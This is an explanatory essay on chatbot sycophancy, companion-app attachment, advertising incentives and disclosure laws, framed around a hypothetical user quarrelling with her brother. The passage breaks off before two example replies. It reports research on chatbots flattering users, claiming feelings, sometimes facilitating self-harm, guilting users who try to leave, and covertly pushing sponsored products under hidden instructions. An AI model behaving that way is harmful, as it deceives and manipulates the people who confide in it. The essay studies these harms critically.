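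About 50 cases come close to what might happen to Ruth. These users had sent relatives, former partners or people they were attracted to messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. The messages often led to arguments or rejection. Many users regretted sending them, some at once, and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A similar number of users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods, including conspiracies against them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most still held these beliefs and expressed no regret.

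In a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, partly because the researchers counted regret as one of those signs. It stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know they had been misled.

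These ratings don't show how users would have rated a more balanced reply to the same message. People who rate conversations may also not be typical, which limits another finding from this collection, that potentially distorting conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase also appeared within the most affected topics, so more discussion of those topics doesn't fully explain it. But users may have become more willing to describe their troubles, or troubled users may have become more likely to leave ratings. Anthropic says it can't identify the cause.

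### Delusional spirals

In the most serious reports, people became convinced over long exchanges with a chatbot that they had made a great scientific discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose conversations had gone badly wrong. One of the 19 died by suicide, and others damaged their careers and relationships.

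In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or was conscious. When someone expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, it was far more likely than usual to express romantic interest back soon afterwards. On average, conversations ran more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest. The chatbots often responded to suicidal thoughts with sympathy and advice to seek help, but in about one case in ten they encouraged or facilitated self-harm.

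These cases can show a lot about how chatbots harm people, but not how likely that harm is or how chatbots usually affect people. Moore and colleagues recruited people who said that a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group, and left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Because of this selection, every case they studied was severe.

There is also no comparison group, so we can't tell from the logs which features of the conversations mattered. The researchers found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (the article also gives a figure of 80%), but they counted summaries of what the user had said as sycophancy. Chatbots routinely paraphrase people who come to them for support, and most of those people do not become deluded. The chatbots may have started the delusions, strengthened ones that some of the 19 were already developing, or merely recorded them.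 About four in five conversations involved GPT-4o, an older model.

But the small average effects in the trials don't rule out rare, severe harm either. If such harm happened to one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 chatbot users would have about a one-in-ten chance of including at least one case. Trials also monitor their participants and usually limit how long they talk, while some of the 19 exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot within months.

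## What the company behind the chatbot stands to gain

If a friend tells Ruth to keep her distance from Tom, she can usually guess what the friend might gain. Perhaps the friend never liked him, or wants to see more of her. A chatbot has no such motives, but its owner earns money when people come back, subscribe, see advertisements or supply data. The owner also writes the instructions that shape its replies.

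### Time spent and return visits

OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Tom's Guide reported a similar, earlier commitment in *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting*.

The promise covers how long people spend with the chatbot but not how often they return. In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in The New York Times that people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o update before its release were more likely to come back daily. They also reported that the head of ChatGPT later set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of that year. People also return to a product because it is good, so this doesn't mean OpenAI wanted anyone to become dependent. But Ruth's nightly messages about Tom and someone else's nightly Spanish practice add equally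 to a count of daily users.

Companion apps rely on attachment more openly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied how these apps respond when a user wants to leave and the company would prefer them to stay. They collected replies to 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps, including Replika, Chai and Character.AI. Roughly four in ten replies contained an emotional appeal, such as an attempt to make the user feel guilty, a hint at something they would miss, or a description of the character physically holding them back. The wellness app Flourish produced no such appeals, so companies can evidently avoid them.

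The team then tested these farewells on 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones drew up to 14 times as many further messages as an ordinary goodbye, partly because few people write anything after an ordinary goodbye. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The farewells also made them more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, especially when the wording was needy or coercive. A company that looked only at message counts would miss this effect. The study doesn't show whether anyone at these companies asked for such farewells or whether the models learned them from romantic fiction and users' reactions.

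### Subscriptions

A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a month as for ten hours, but longer conversations use more computing power, which the company has to pay for. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because people used it so much. A company that earns its money from subscriptions therefore has little reason to prolong a conversation with Ruth.

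A chatbot company has a reason to keep subscribers from cancelling, and their attachment to the chatbot helps. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown fond of it protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. It still removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite their attachment. Replika has sold closeness more directly. For years its free version offered a friend, and users had to pay for a romantic partner.

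### Advertising beside the conversation

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In August, OpenAI put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year and its weekly users at more than a billion (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). That is about a dollar a year per user, while a subscriber to Go, the cheapest paid plan, pays $96 a year in the United States. For now a subscriber brings in far more than a person who sees advertisements, but most users don't subscribe, and advertising has only just begun in many countries.

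ChatGPT shows labelled advertisements below replies on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that they don't influence the answers and that advertisers never see anyone's chats. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that one system writes the reply while another uses a language model to interpret the conversation and propose advertisements. OpenAI therefore analyses Ruth's messages to sell advertising.

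If the rules work as written, Ruth would see no advertisement beside her account of the quarrel. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), in the version of 20 November, bars advertisements from conversations that involve relationship distress, loneliness, grief or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. But this rule only governs where advertisements appear. If Ruth has personalisation and memory switched on, her past chats can help select the advertisements in later ones, and neither the policy nor the help page exempts distressing chats. If she asks about holidays next week, an advertisement beside that chat could in principle reflect what she wrote about her brother.

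OpenAI has also relaxed its advertising rules. At launch it ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics". In April it stopped blocking them by default near medical, legal and financial advice, but still barred them from sensitive conversations. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the launch announcement still carried the old wording in August, and that the analytics company SE Ranking had found advertisements on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts. Those prompts were commercial queries, so the figure doesn't show that advertisements reached people confiding an illness.

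A study described in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* found that lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements. This could be because people with less money choose the free plan, but they are also the least able to pay for a therapist instead.

Anthropic took the opposite position in February 2026, saying in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would carry no advertisements and that no advertiser would influence its replies. It argued that people bring Claude personal troubles, and that advertising would give the company a reason to get them to use it more. Anthropic could still change course, and promised only to explain itself if it did. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Anthropic will change course, as OpenAI did after Altman called advertising a last resort.

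Google shows advertisements in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI features of its search engine. But in spring 2026 it had no plans to put them in its chatbot, Gemini, according to Fastline Marketing Group's *What the platform launched, what observers found*. Fastline is a marketing agency, so its article is not the strongest source for Google's intentions.

### Chats as data

Meta can profit from a private conversation without placing an advertisement in it. Since 16 December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram in most regions, as Meta (2025) announced. Someone who chats about hiking might later see advertisements for boots. *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025) reports that users can't opt out, although they can adjust their general advertising preferences.

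Meta exempts from ad targeting any conversation about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The list does not include family quarrels or loneliness. If Ruth had typed her story into Meta AI, the company could have used it to choose her advertisements, perhaps for flowers or a weekend away.

It could also have learned something about Tom without anyone asking him, even if he had never opened the chatbot. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that, under its revised privacy policy, Facebook records what other people tell its AI about a user.

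Chats also help companies train their models. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all trained on ordinary users' conversations unless the user refused, and Meta trained on conversations with its AI too. Anthropic had not done this by default before it changed its terms in August 2025. It then asked users to choose, with the switch already set to "on", and extended storage to five years for those who agreed. Training on chats gives the company a better product, which may benefit Ruth as well. But training on users' approval is also one of the things that make a chatbot more agreeable.

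### When the sponsor is in the answer

Users can easily see a label below a reply, but a company could instead use hidden standing instructions to make the chatbot favour a sponsor. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, and participants could then keep the book or exchange it for a dollar. A fifth of the books had been picked at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

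| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

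Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting those books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to argue for them tripled the rate. All five models were about equally persuasive.

The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero, as most people did. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot noticed any bias, and 14.6% of those who talked to the secretive one. People who did notice could usually name the right books, so the hard part was suspecting anything at all. The secretive chatbot, which had to be subtle, sold fewer sponsored books than the persuading one.

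The label helped people notice the promotion much more than it helped them resist it. It lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the published standard errors, the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot far more persuasive than the search page.

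Participants probably lost little. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the others, and people who had been persuaded were about as likely to keep their book as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points, from roughly a third. A real sponsor, however, may be paying because its product is overpriced. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to.

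*Just Ask for a Table* also reports that users could counter sponsored recommendations from twelve models with a short request for a comparison table. This works because a table puts the prices side by side. A table would not help Ruth check advice about Tom, and a company can slant a chatbot's responses without promoting a product. In July 2025, users extracted the hidden instructions for Ani, a companion character in xAI's Grok app, which called for an extremely jealous girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user. Anthropic publishes the standing instructions for its own Claude apps, so outsiders can check them for instructions like these. Other businesses that build products on Claude models seldom publish theirs.

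### No privilege for confessions

As Altman himself warned in 2025, conversations with a chatbot generally have no legal protection, unlike what a patient tells a doctor or a client tells a lawyer in most countries.

In February 2026, an American court considered whether conversations with a chatbot are confidential, in *United States v. Heppner*. A man charged with fraud had used Claude to work on his defence and then given the results to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that the prosecution could have them. Claude is not a lawyer, the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose data to the authorities, so he could not reasonably have expected confidentiality. In the same month, a court in Michigan ruled that a plaintiff without a lawyer did not have to hand over material prepared with ChatGPT. But that decision protected preparation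 for a lawsuit, so it wouldn't cover a personal conversation about a relative.

Ruth's conversations with a friend would not usually be privileged either, but the friend would remember only some of what she said, while the company may have a record of every word. If she and Tom ever went to court over their father's estate, his lawyers could ask for that record. Courts can also order a company to hand over conversations from people who have nothing to do with the case. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news publishers that were suing it over copyright.

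### A service mistaken for a friend

In his essay *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes two kinds of trust. We trust friends because we know their character and intentions, whereas we can trust a bank or an airline without knowing anyone there because laws, inspections and reputations make it behave predictably. Schneier argues that people already confuse the two when they think of companies as friends, and that chatbots will make the confusion much worse because they talk like people. Users will then trust a service as they would a friend, and its owner will be free to exploit that trust.

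Schneier's remedy is to make the service trustworthy, since it can't become a friend. Doctors, lawyers and accountants need intimate knowledge of their clients, so the law obliges them to act in their clients' interests. Schneier wants a similar obligation for companies that hold people's data, an idea the legal scholar Jack Balkin had developed under the name "information fiduciaries". Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed a duty of loyalty, which would forbid a company to use people's data or design its products in ways that conflict with their interests. Under such a duty, the company behind a companion app would struggle to defend a reply that makes a user feel guilty for going to bed.

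Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such a duty would conflict with the one directors already owe to shareholders, particularly at firms that depend on advertising. That seems to me a reason to write the duty precisely, or to restrict the advertising, more than a reason to do without the duty. It is harder to decide what loyalty requires. Ruth wants sympathy tonight, but she probably also wants to still have a relationship with her brother next year, and a loyal adviser would have to weigh the two.

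### Whether the market punishes betrayal

A company that betrays its users' trust may lose them, and that threat sometimes corrects its behavior quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within days, amid public complaints. But users can't punish a company for influence they don't notice, and more than three-quarters of Salvi and colleagues' participants did not notice when a chatbot was steering them. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that advertisements had had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Users may have judged correctly that the answers were still independent, but they would probably have given the same ratings if the answers had been subtly slanted.

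Paid products avoid some of these conflicts because the company does not sell subscribers' attention to advertisers. *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (University of Sydney, 2026) argues that advertising rewards a platform for holding users' attention whether or not that helps them. But a paid chatbot can still have hidden instructions, and charging for access excludes people like the survey participant who used a chatbot because it was free.

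Commercial motives also can't explain everything that might go wrong between Ruth and Tom. Claude still sided with users too readily in many relationship conversations after Anthropic had ruled out advertising, and Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models became sycophantic with no business behind them. A ban on chatbot advertising would have changed neither result. Money probably matters more afterwards, when a company that finds its chatbot too agreeable has to work to make it less so and may end up with a product that people like less.

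## Whether disclaimers and reminders work

The company could show Ruth one of three notices before she types anything about Tom. An AI notice would tell her she is talking to a machine. An agreement notice would tell her the chatbot tends to side with whoever is using it. A company notice would tell her who runs the chatbot and how they profit from her conversations.

Ruth already knows that she is talking to a machine. She may not know that the chatbot would probably have sympathised with Tom too, or that its owner gains if she comes back every evening. A notice that chatbots tend to agree with their users might help if the danger is that the chatbot hardens her view of the quarrel. A notice about the owner's interests might help if the danger is that the chatbot leads her toward a view that suits someone else. But most rules on chatbot notices require only a notice that the user is talking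 to an AI.

Many chatbots also display a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". According to a post on the Oxford Uehiro blog, this is probably not enough to protect people from the pitfalls of treating a language model as a person. The line also leaves out the direction of the mistakes, so Ruth will probably think of wrong dates and invented references, not of mistakes that are usually in her favour.

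### What the law requires

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the operator must tell users, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The law applies to users of any age but, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, excludes systems that people use primarily for research, technical assistance or efficiency. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that its product is not a companion, even if Ruth uses it as one.

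She would never see the three-hour reminders anyway, because her conversation about Tom lasted 15 minutes. Even the heaviest users in Fang and colleagues' study averaged less than half an hour a day. The reminders would mainly reach people who talk for far longer, such as some of those whose delusional conversations Moore and colleagues examined.

California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires an AI notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

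Ruth is an adult who knows she is using a chatbot, so she would probably have no right to a notice in California, though she might see one anyway. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law lets people sue but does not explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, so cautious companies may show the notice to everyone.

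An earlier version of the bill, as the California Assembly summarised it, would have required operators to give every user a notice at the start and every three hours. Operators would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators kept a narrower version of the notice in the final law and dropped the requirement about the chatbots' behaviour.

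Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change, shows that this duty and its timing stayed the same. A delay to December 2026 covers only machine-readable marks on the output of older systems, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising*.

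The Act doesn't mention reminders. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice is enough in most cases, but companies are expected to give periodic reminders in riskier ones, including AI companions and long conversations with people who may be distressed. A company can't rely on the exception for obvious cases if the general public, including children and people who know little about AI, can use the chatbot. Ruth should therefore get a notice, and a line buried in the terms and conditions would not count as one.

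China's rules cover services that provide continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of talking. Five government bodies issued the rules on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* reports that work assistants are among the exemptions. An earlier draft, described in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, required services to tell users clearly that they were talking to an AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final wording may differ.

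If Ruth talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes every evening for a year, and each set of rules applied to the chatbot, she could expect roughly the following.

| Place | AI notice | Reminders in long conversations | Ruth's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user, once a day | Every three hours | 365 notices, no reminders |
| California | Users who might be misled, and known minors | Every three hours, for known minors | Possibly nothing |
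| European Union | Every user, by the first interaction, unless obvious | Expected in riskier cases | One notice, perhaps with reminders |
| China (draft) | Every user | Break prompt after two hours | A notice, no break prompts |

None of these requirements would make the company tell Ruth that its chatbot tends to agree with her, or what the company gains from her use. Some rules come closer. Under the EU guidelines, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as bookings, is expected to disclose whom it is acting for, but that means the person who gave it the task, not the company that built it. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots requires a chatbot that advertises a product in conversation to label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. This discloses a commercial interest of the company, but the law covers only one kind of chatbot and one way of making money.

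Legislators can also regulate the replies themselves. The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in January, would forbid operators to offer minors a chatbot that engages in "flattery or sycophancy". It would cover almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, not only companion chatbots. The bill does not define sycophancy, so a court might have to decide whether it includes telling a 15-year-old that her essay is good.

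### People who don't already know

An AI notice is most useful to someone who could be fooled, and in this story that might be Tom. If Ruth asked an AI agent to email him and arrange a meeting, he could easily think she had written the email herself. Under the EU guidelines, the agent should tell him that it is an AI acting for her. If a chatbot only drafted the same email and Ruth sent it, the duty would not apply, because Tom would be dealing with Ruth, and he might not learn that a chatbot wrote it.

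Some users may also know that a chatbot is not human but misunderstand what it is. For example, some people in Moore and colleagues' study may have believed a chatbot's claim to have feelings. The notice "You are not communicating with a human" does not contradict that belief. To correct it, a notice would have to address the claim about feelings, and it would work better if the chatbot stopped making the claim.

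Most people who confide in chatbots, though, already know before they see the notice that the chatbot isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, two researchers who have criticised mandatory reminders, cite multiple studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew this and became strongly attached anyway. *Beyond humanism*, a study of companion chatbots, similarly describes how users know that they are talking to a computer but can still feel that they are talking to "someone".

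### AI labels and persuasion

Even when a label tells people something new, it may not make them harder to persuade. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in July 2024, in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it and rated their support again. Few people had strong opinions about the four policies, which included paying college athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about who wrote them.

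The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

The most useful comparison for lawmakers is between the AI label and no label, because a labelling law would make that change. The difference was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. However, 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that an AI wrote the message, so this comparison is a weaker test of how people's beliefs about the author influence them.

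Comparing the AI label with the human label is a sharper test. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label, with an interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. When the researchers left out people who had not believed their label, the gap grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. Older participants reacted about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one. The AI label may therefore make a message slightly less persuasive, but even a gap of 2.89 points would leave about 70% of the message's effect.

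Other experiments suggest that a label can make people doubt a text without changing their opinion of its subject. In a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made the article seem less accurate and made people less interested in the policy, but did not change their support for it. Making the use of AI more prominent reduced the loss of perceived accuracy, which suggests that more emphatic reminders may not make people more sceptical.

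Labels seem to work better on pictures. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In the first of two experiments, a label describing the image as AI-generated lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and one describing it as manipulated lowered belief by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined "generated using artificial intelligence" with a warning that the image "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI labels had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

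The difference between pictures and arguments makes sense. A photograph is evidence that something happened only because of how it was made, so learning that an AI generated it removes most of its value as evidence. An argument for paying college athletes is as good or bad as its reasons, whoever wrote it. Ruth could reasonably judge the chatbot's advice the same way, and a notice about its author gives her no particular reason to reject it.

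### From a policy message to a private conversation

Gallegos and colleagues' participants each read one message on a subject that hardly affected them. Ruth, by contrast, writes back, cares about the answer and may return the next evening. Researchers disagree about whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. In the experiment Petrova described, conversation had no advantage, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a large one. Neither result shows whether a label matters more in a conversation than on a single message.

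An AI notice would probably do even less for Ruth, because it would not change what she believes. Gallegos and colleagues' labels did change what people believed about the author, and still had no clear effect. Ruth would also see the notice so often that she might stop reading it, a problem that designers call "banner blindness" and that the Commission's guidelines mention.

But a notice could matter more in Ruth's case. Gallegos and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use evidence and expert opinion, and they suspect that doubts about the source weaken factual arguments less than other kinds. They expect a label to have a larger effect on more personal, human-sounding messages, and much of what a chatbot tells Ruth would be personal. Their label also described the AI as an "expert", which no law requires and which may have offset some people's distrust.

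The best evidence on personal conflicts supports the pessimistic view that disclaimers do little. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined quarrels, approval changed people's judgement about as much when they thought it came from an AI as when they thought it came from a person. The experiment used a single reply, so it doesn't show whether an AI notice would make a difference over weeks of confiding.

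These findings create a problem for lawmakers. Yin and colleagues found that people feel less heard when they believe an AI wrote a reply, so an AI label can make a conversation less comforting without reducing its influence. That is close to the wrong result if the notice is meant to help people "calibrate their trust", as the Commission puts it. Ruth would lose some of the sympathy, which was probably doing her good, but keep the one-sided opinion of Tom.

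However, the loss of comfort is probably small for someone like Ruth. In the labelling experiments, some people believed a human had written to them, and the comparison measured how much comfort they would lose by learning otherwise. Ruth already knows that a machine writes the replies that comfort her, so another notice may change neither the comfort nor the influence.

### Whether reminders can do harm

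Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University think repeatedly reminding people that they are talking to a chatbot could harm them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the opinion paper they published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, but they are mainly concerned about lonely or distressed people who have sought out a chatbot.

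Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could hurt some users in two ways. Someone who feels supported only by a chatbot may feel even more alone when told again that it isn't a person. Researchers have described users who get comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human. In extreme cases, they warn, reminding people that their companion does not exist in this reality could encourage thoughts of leaving it to join the companion. They cite a young person who died by suicide and expressed this wish in a final message.

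Reminders might also strengthen the attachment they are supposed to weaken. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer. Reminding a teenager that the chatbot isn't human could therefore encourage them to say more, because it also reminds them that nobody at school will hear what they say.

This last argument is in tension with the claim that users already know what they are talking to. If people learn nothing new from a reminder, it is hard to see why it would change how attached they are. Both claims can be true only if the reminder works by drawing attention to something people know but are not thinking about. The evidence on confiding is also mixed. In Warren-Smith and colleagues' small experiment, people wrote more to a chatbot introduced as a human.

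Supporters of reminders also make an argument about attention. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, published before the opinion paper, quoted the New York lawmaker Alex Bores, who accepted that users know they are talking to an AI but thought that they gradually start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". This is a better defence of reminders than the idea that people have forgotten what they are using, because people can respond to something as if it were real while knowing that it isn't, as readers do when they are upset by the death of a character in a novel.

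The disagreement is therefore about how people react when a notice interrupts them while they are absorbed. Bores expects the person to step back, while Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect some people to feel rejected. Both could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times. Ruth might shrug off the notice while complaining about the deposit but find it cruel on the night her father goes into hospital.

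*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a case that lends some support to both sides. A Reddit user had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one chatbot over more than a year when an update made it more distant. The user felt rejected and grieved, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't human, and stopped using it entirely. The distance hurt, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would expect, but it also ended the dependence. However, the update changed the chatbot's behavior in every reply, which is a much larger intervention than a notice every three hours.

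Nobody appears to have published a trial of timed reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. In a useful trial, researchers would assign regular users of a companion app to receive reminders at fixed times, reminders that pause when the conversation becomes distressing, or no reminders. They would then track users' attachment, loneliness and distress for some weeks. They would also need to analyze the results separately for people who were lonely at the start, because a small benefit for most users could hide serious harm to a few.

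Without such a trial, regulators are guessing. The Commission expects reminders where users may be distressed or become attached, which is where Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect the most harm. California requires them for minors, including some of the people Campos-Castillo worries about. The potential harm is a reason to allow companies some freedom over the timing and wording of reminders, and to make them report what happens. It doesn't seem to me a good reason to repeal these laws, since it is no better established than the benefit.

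A prompt to take a break may be easier to defend than a statement that the chatbot isn't human. It doesn't depend on telling users anything new, and it needn't belittle a relationship that matters to them. It also works against the emotional appeals that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps making when users tried to leave. California's reminder for minors combines the two messages, so even good data on its effects would not show which one caused them.

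### Telling users that the chatbot tends to agree

An agreement notice would at least tell many users something new, but the closest evidence on whether it would help is discouraging. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, a writing assistant shifted people's opinions even when they were warned that it was biased. Wittenberg and colleagues' "could mislead" label made people more sceptical, but it applied to a single image that was misleading. An agreement notice would apply to every reply, including the many that are right, and Ruth would have to work out which ones to doubt.

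She would also need to know how much to doubt them. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that she was in the right, and the chatbot tells her that she was. The value of this verdict depends on how often the chatbot says the same to people who were in the wrong. If a is the share of people in the right whom it approves of, and b is the share of people in the wrong, then after hearing its approval she should put the probability that she was right at

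a / (a + b)

Suppose the chatbot approves of 95% of people who were in the right. If Ruth assumes that it approves of only 10% of those in the wrong, its approval should raise her confidence that she was right from 50% to about 90%. But the models that Cheng and colleagues tested approved of about 51% of the people whom Reddit readers had blamed. With that figure, her confidence should rise only to about 65%. The 95% is invented, and newer models may approve of fewer people who were in the wrong. Still, a notice such as "This chatbot tends to agree with you" fits both cases, so Ruth can't use it to work out how much the approval should raise her confidence.

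The same figures show that criticism from a sycophantic chatbot deserves more weight than its praise. If the chatbot always took a side, it would disapprove of 5% of people in the right and 49% of people in the wrong, so its disapproval should lower Ruth's confidence that she was right from 50% to about 9%. A one-sentence notice could tell users to take the chatbot seriously when it says they were wrong. Companies could also publish each model's approval rates, as they do scores on other tests. Few people would do the arithmetic, but journalists and rival companies might.

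### Telling users who profits

Disclosures like those in company notices have a longer history with human advisers, and the results aren't encouraging. In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When the researchers disclosed this, people discounted the advice, but not by enough. The advisers also exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt this was acceptable once the client had been warned. People ended up making worse estimates than when the conflict of interest wasn't disclosed.

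A chatbot has no conscience, but its designers do, and they might feel freer to lengthen conversations once their company has told users that it profits from long ones. The other half of the result probably applies more directly, because Ruth would find it just as hard to judge how far to discount a company's advice as advice from a person looking at a jar. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, labels on the sponsored books helped people notice the promotion but did not significantly reduce how many chose one.

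Those labels had the advantage of marking particular books. Nobody could attach a similar label to the chatbot's suggestion that Ruth keep her distance from Tom, because no sponsor paid for it. At most, the company could add a general notice that it earns more when she comes back. She would then have to decide whether the advice was good for her, the company or both, without knowing any more about Tom.

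Company notices may still be worth requiring, because people other than Ruth read them. If a company must state how it makes money from private conversations, regulators can check whether the statement is true, and customers can compare it with a competitor's.

### Teaching people beforehand

A notice appears when people want to get on with something else. Teaching them about sycophancy in advance would give them more time to understand it, but general knowledge may not be enough. In Bo and colleagues' study, most of the students who had noticed sycophancy in everyday life still missed it during the task.

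Those students had picked up their knowledge by chance rather than by being taught what to look for. Some programmes against misinformation show people a weakened example of a misleading technique and explain how it works, so that they recognise it later. The Oxford Uehiro post says its authors have proposed an intervention inspired by methods like these, but warns that even this may not overcome people's tendency to treat a talking machine as a person.

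A good lesson on sycophancy could be very short. A teacher could run the test suggested earlier for Ruth, describing the same quarrel to a chatbot from each side in separate conversations, and let the class compare the replies. The students would still have to remember the result months later, when they asked a chatbot about a quarrel of their own.

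## Changing how the chatbot answers

With a warning, Ruth still has to correct a slanted reply herself. The company could instead change the reply by retraining the model, giving it different instructions, or having software reword her message before the model answers it.

### Two replies to Ruth

Here are two possible answers to her first message, both warm. The first takes her side.

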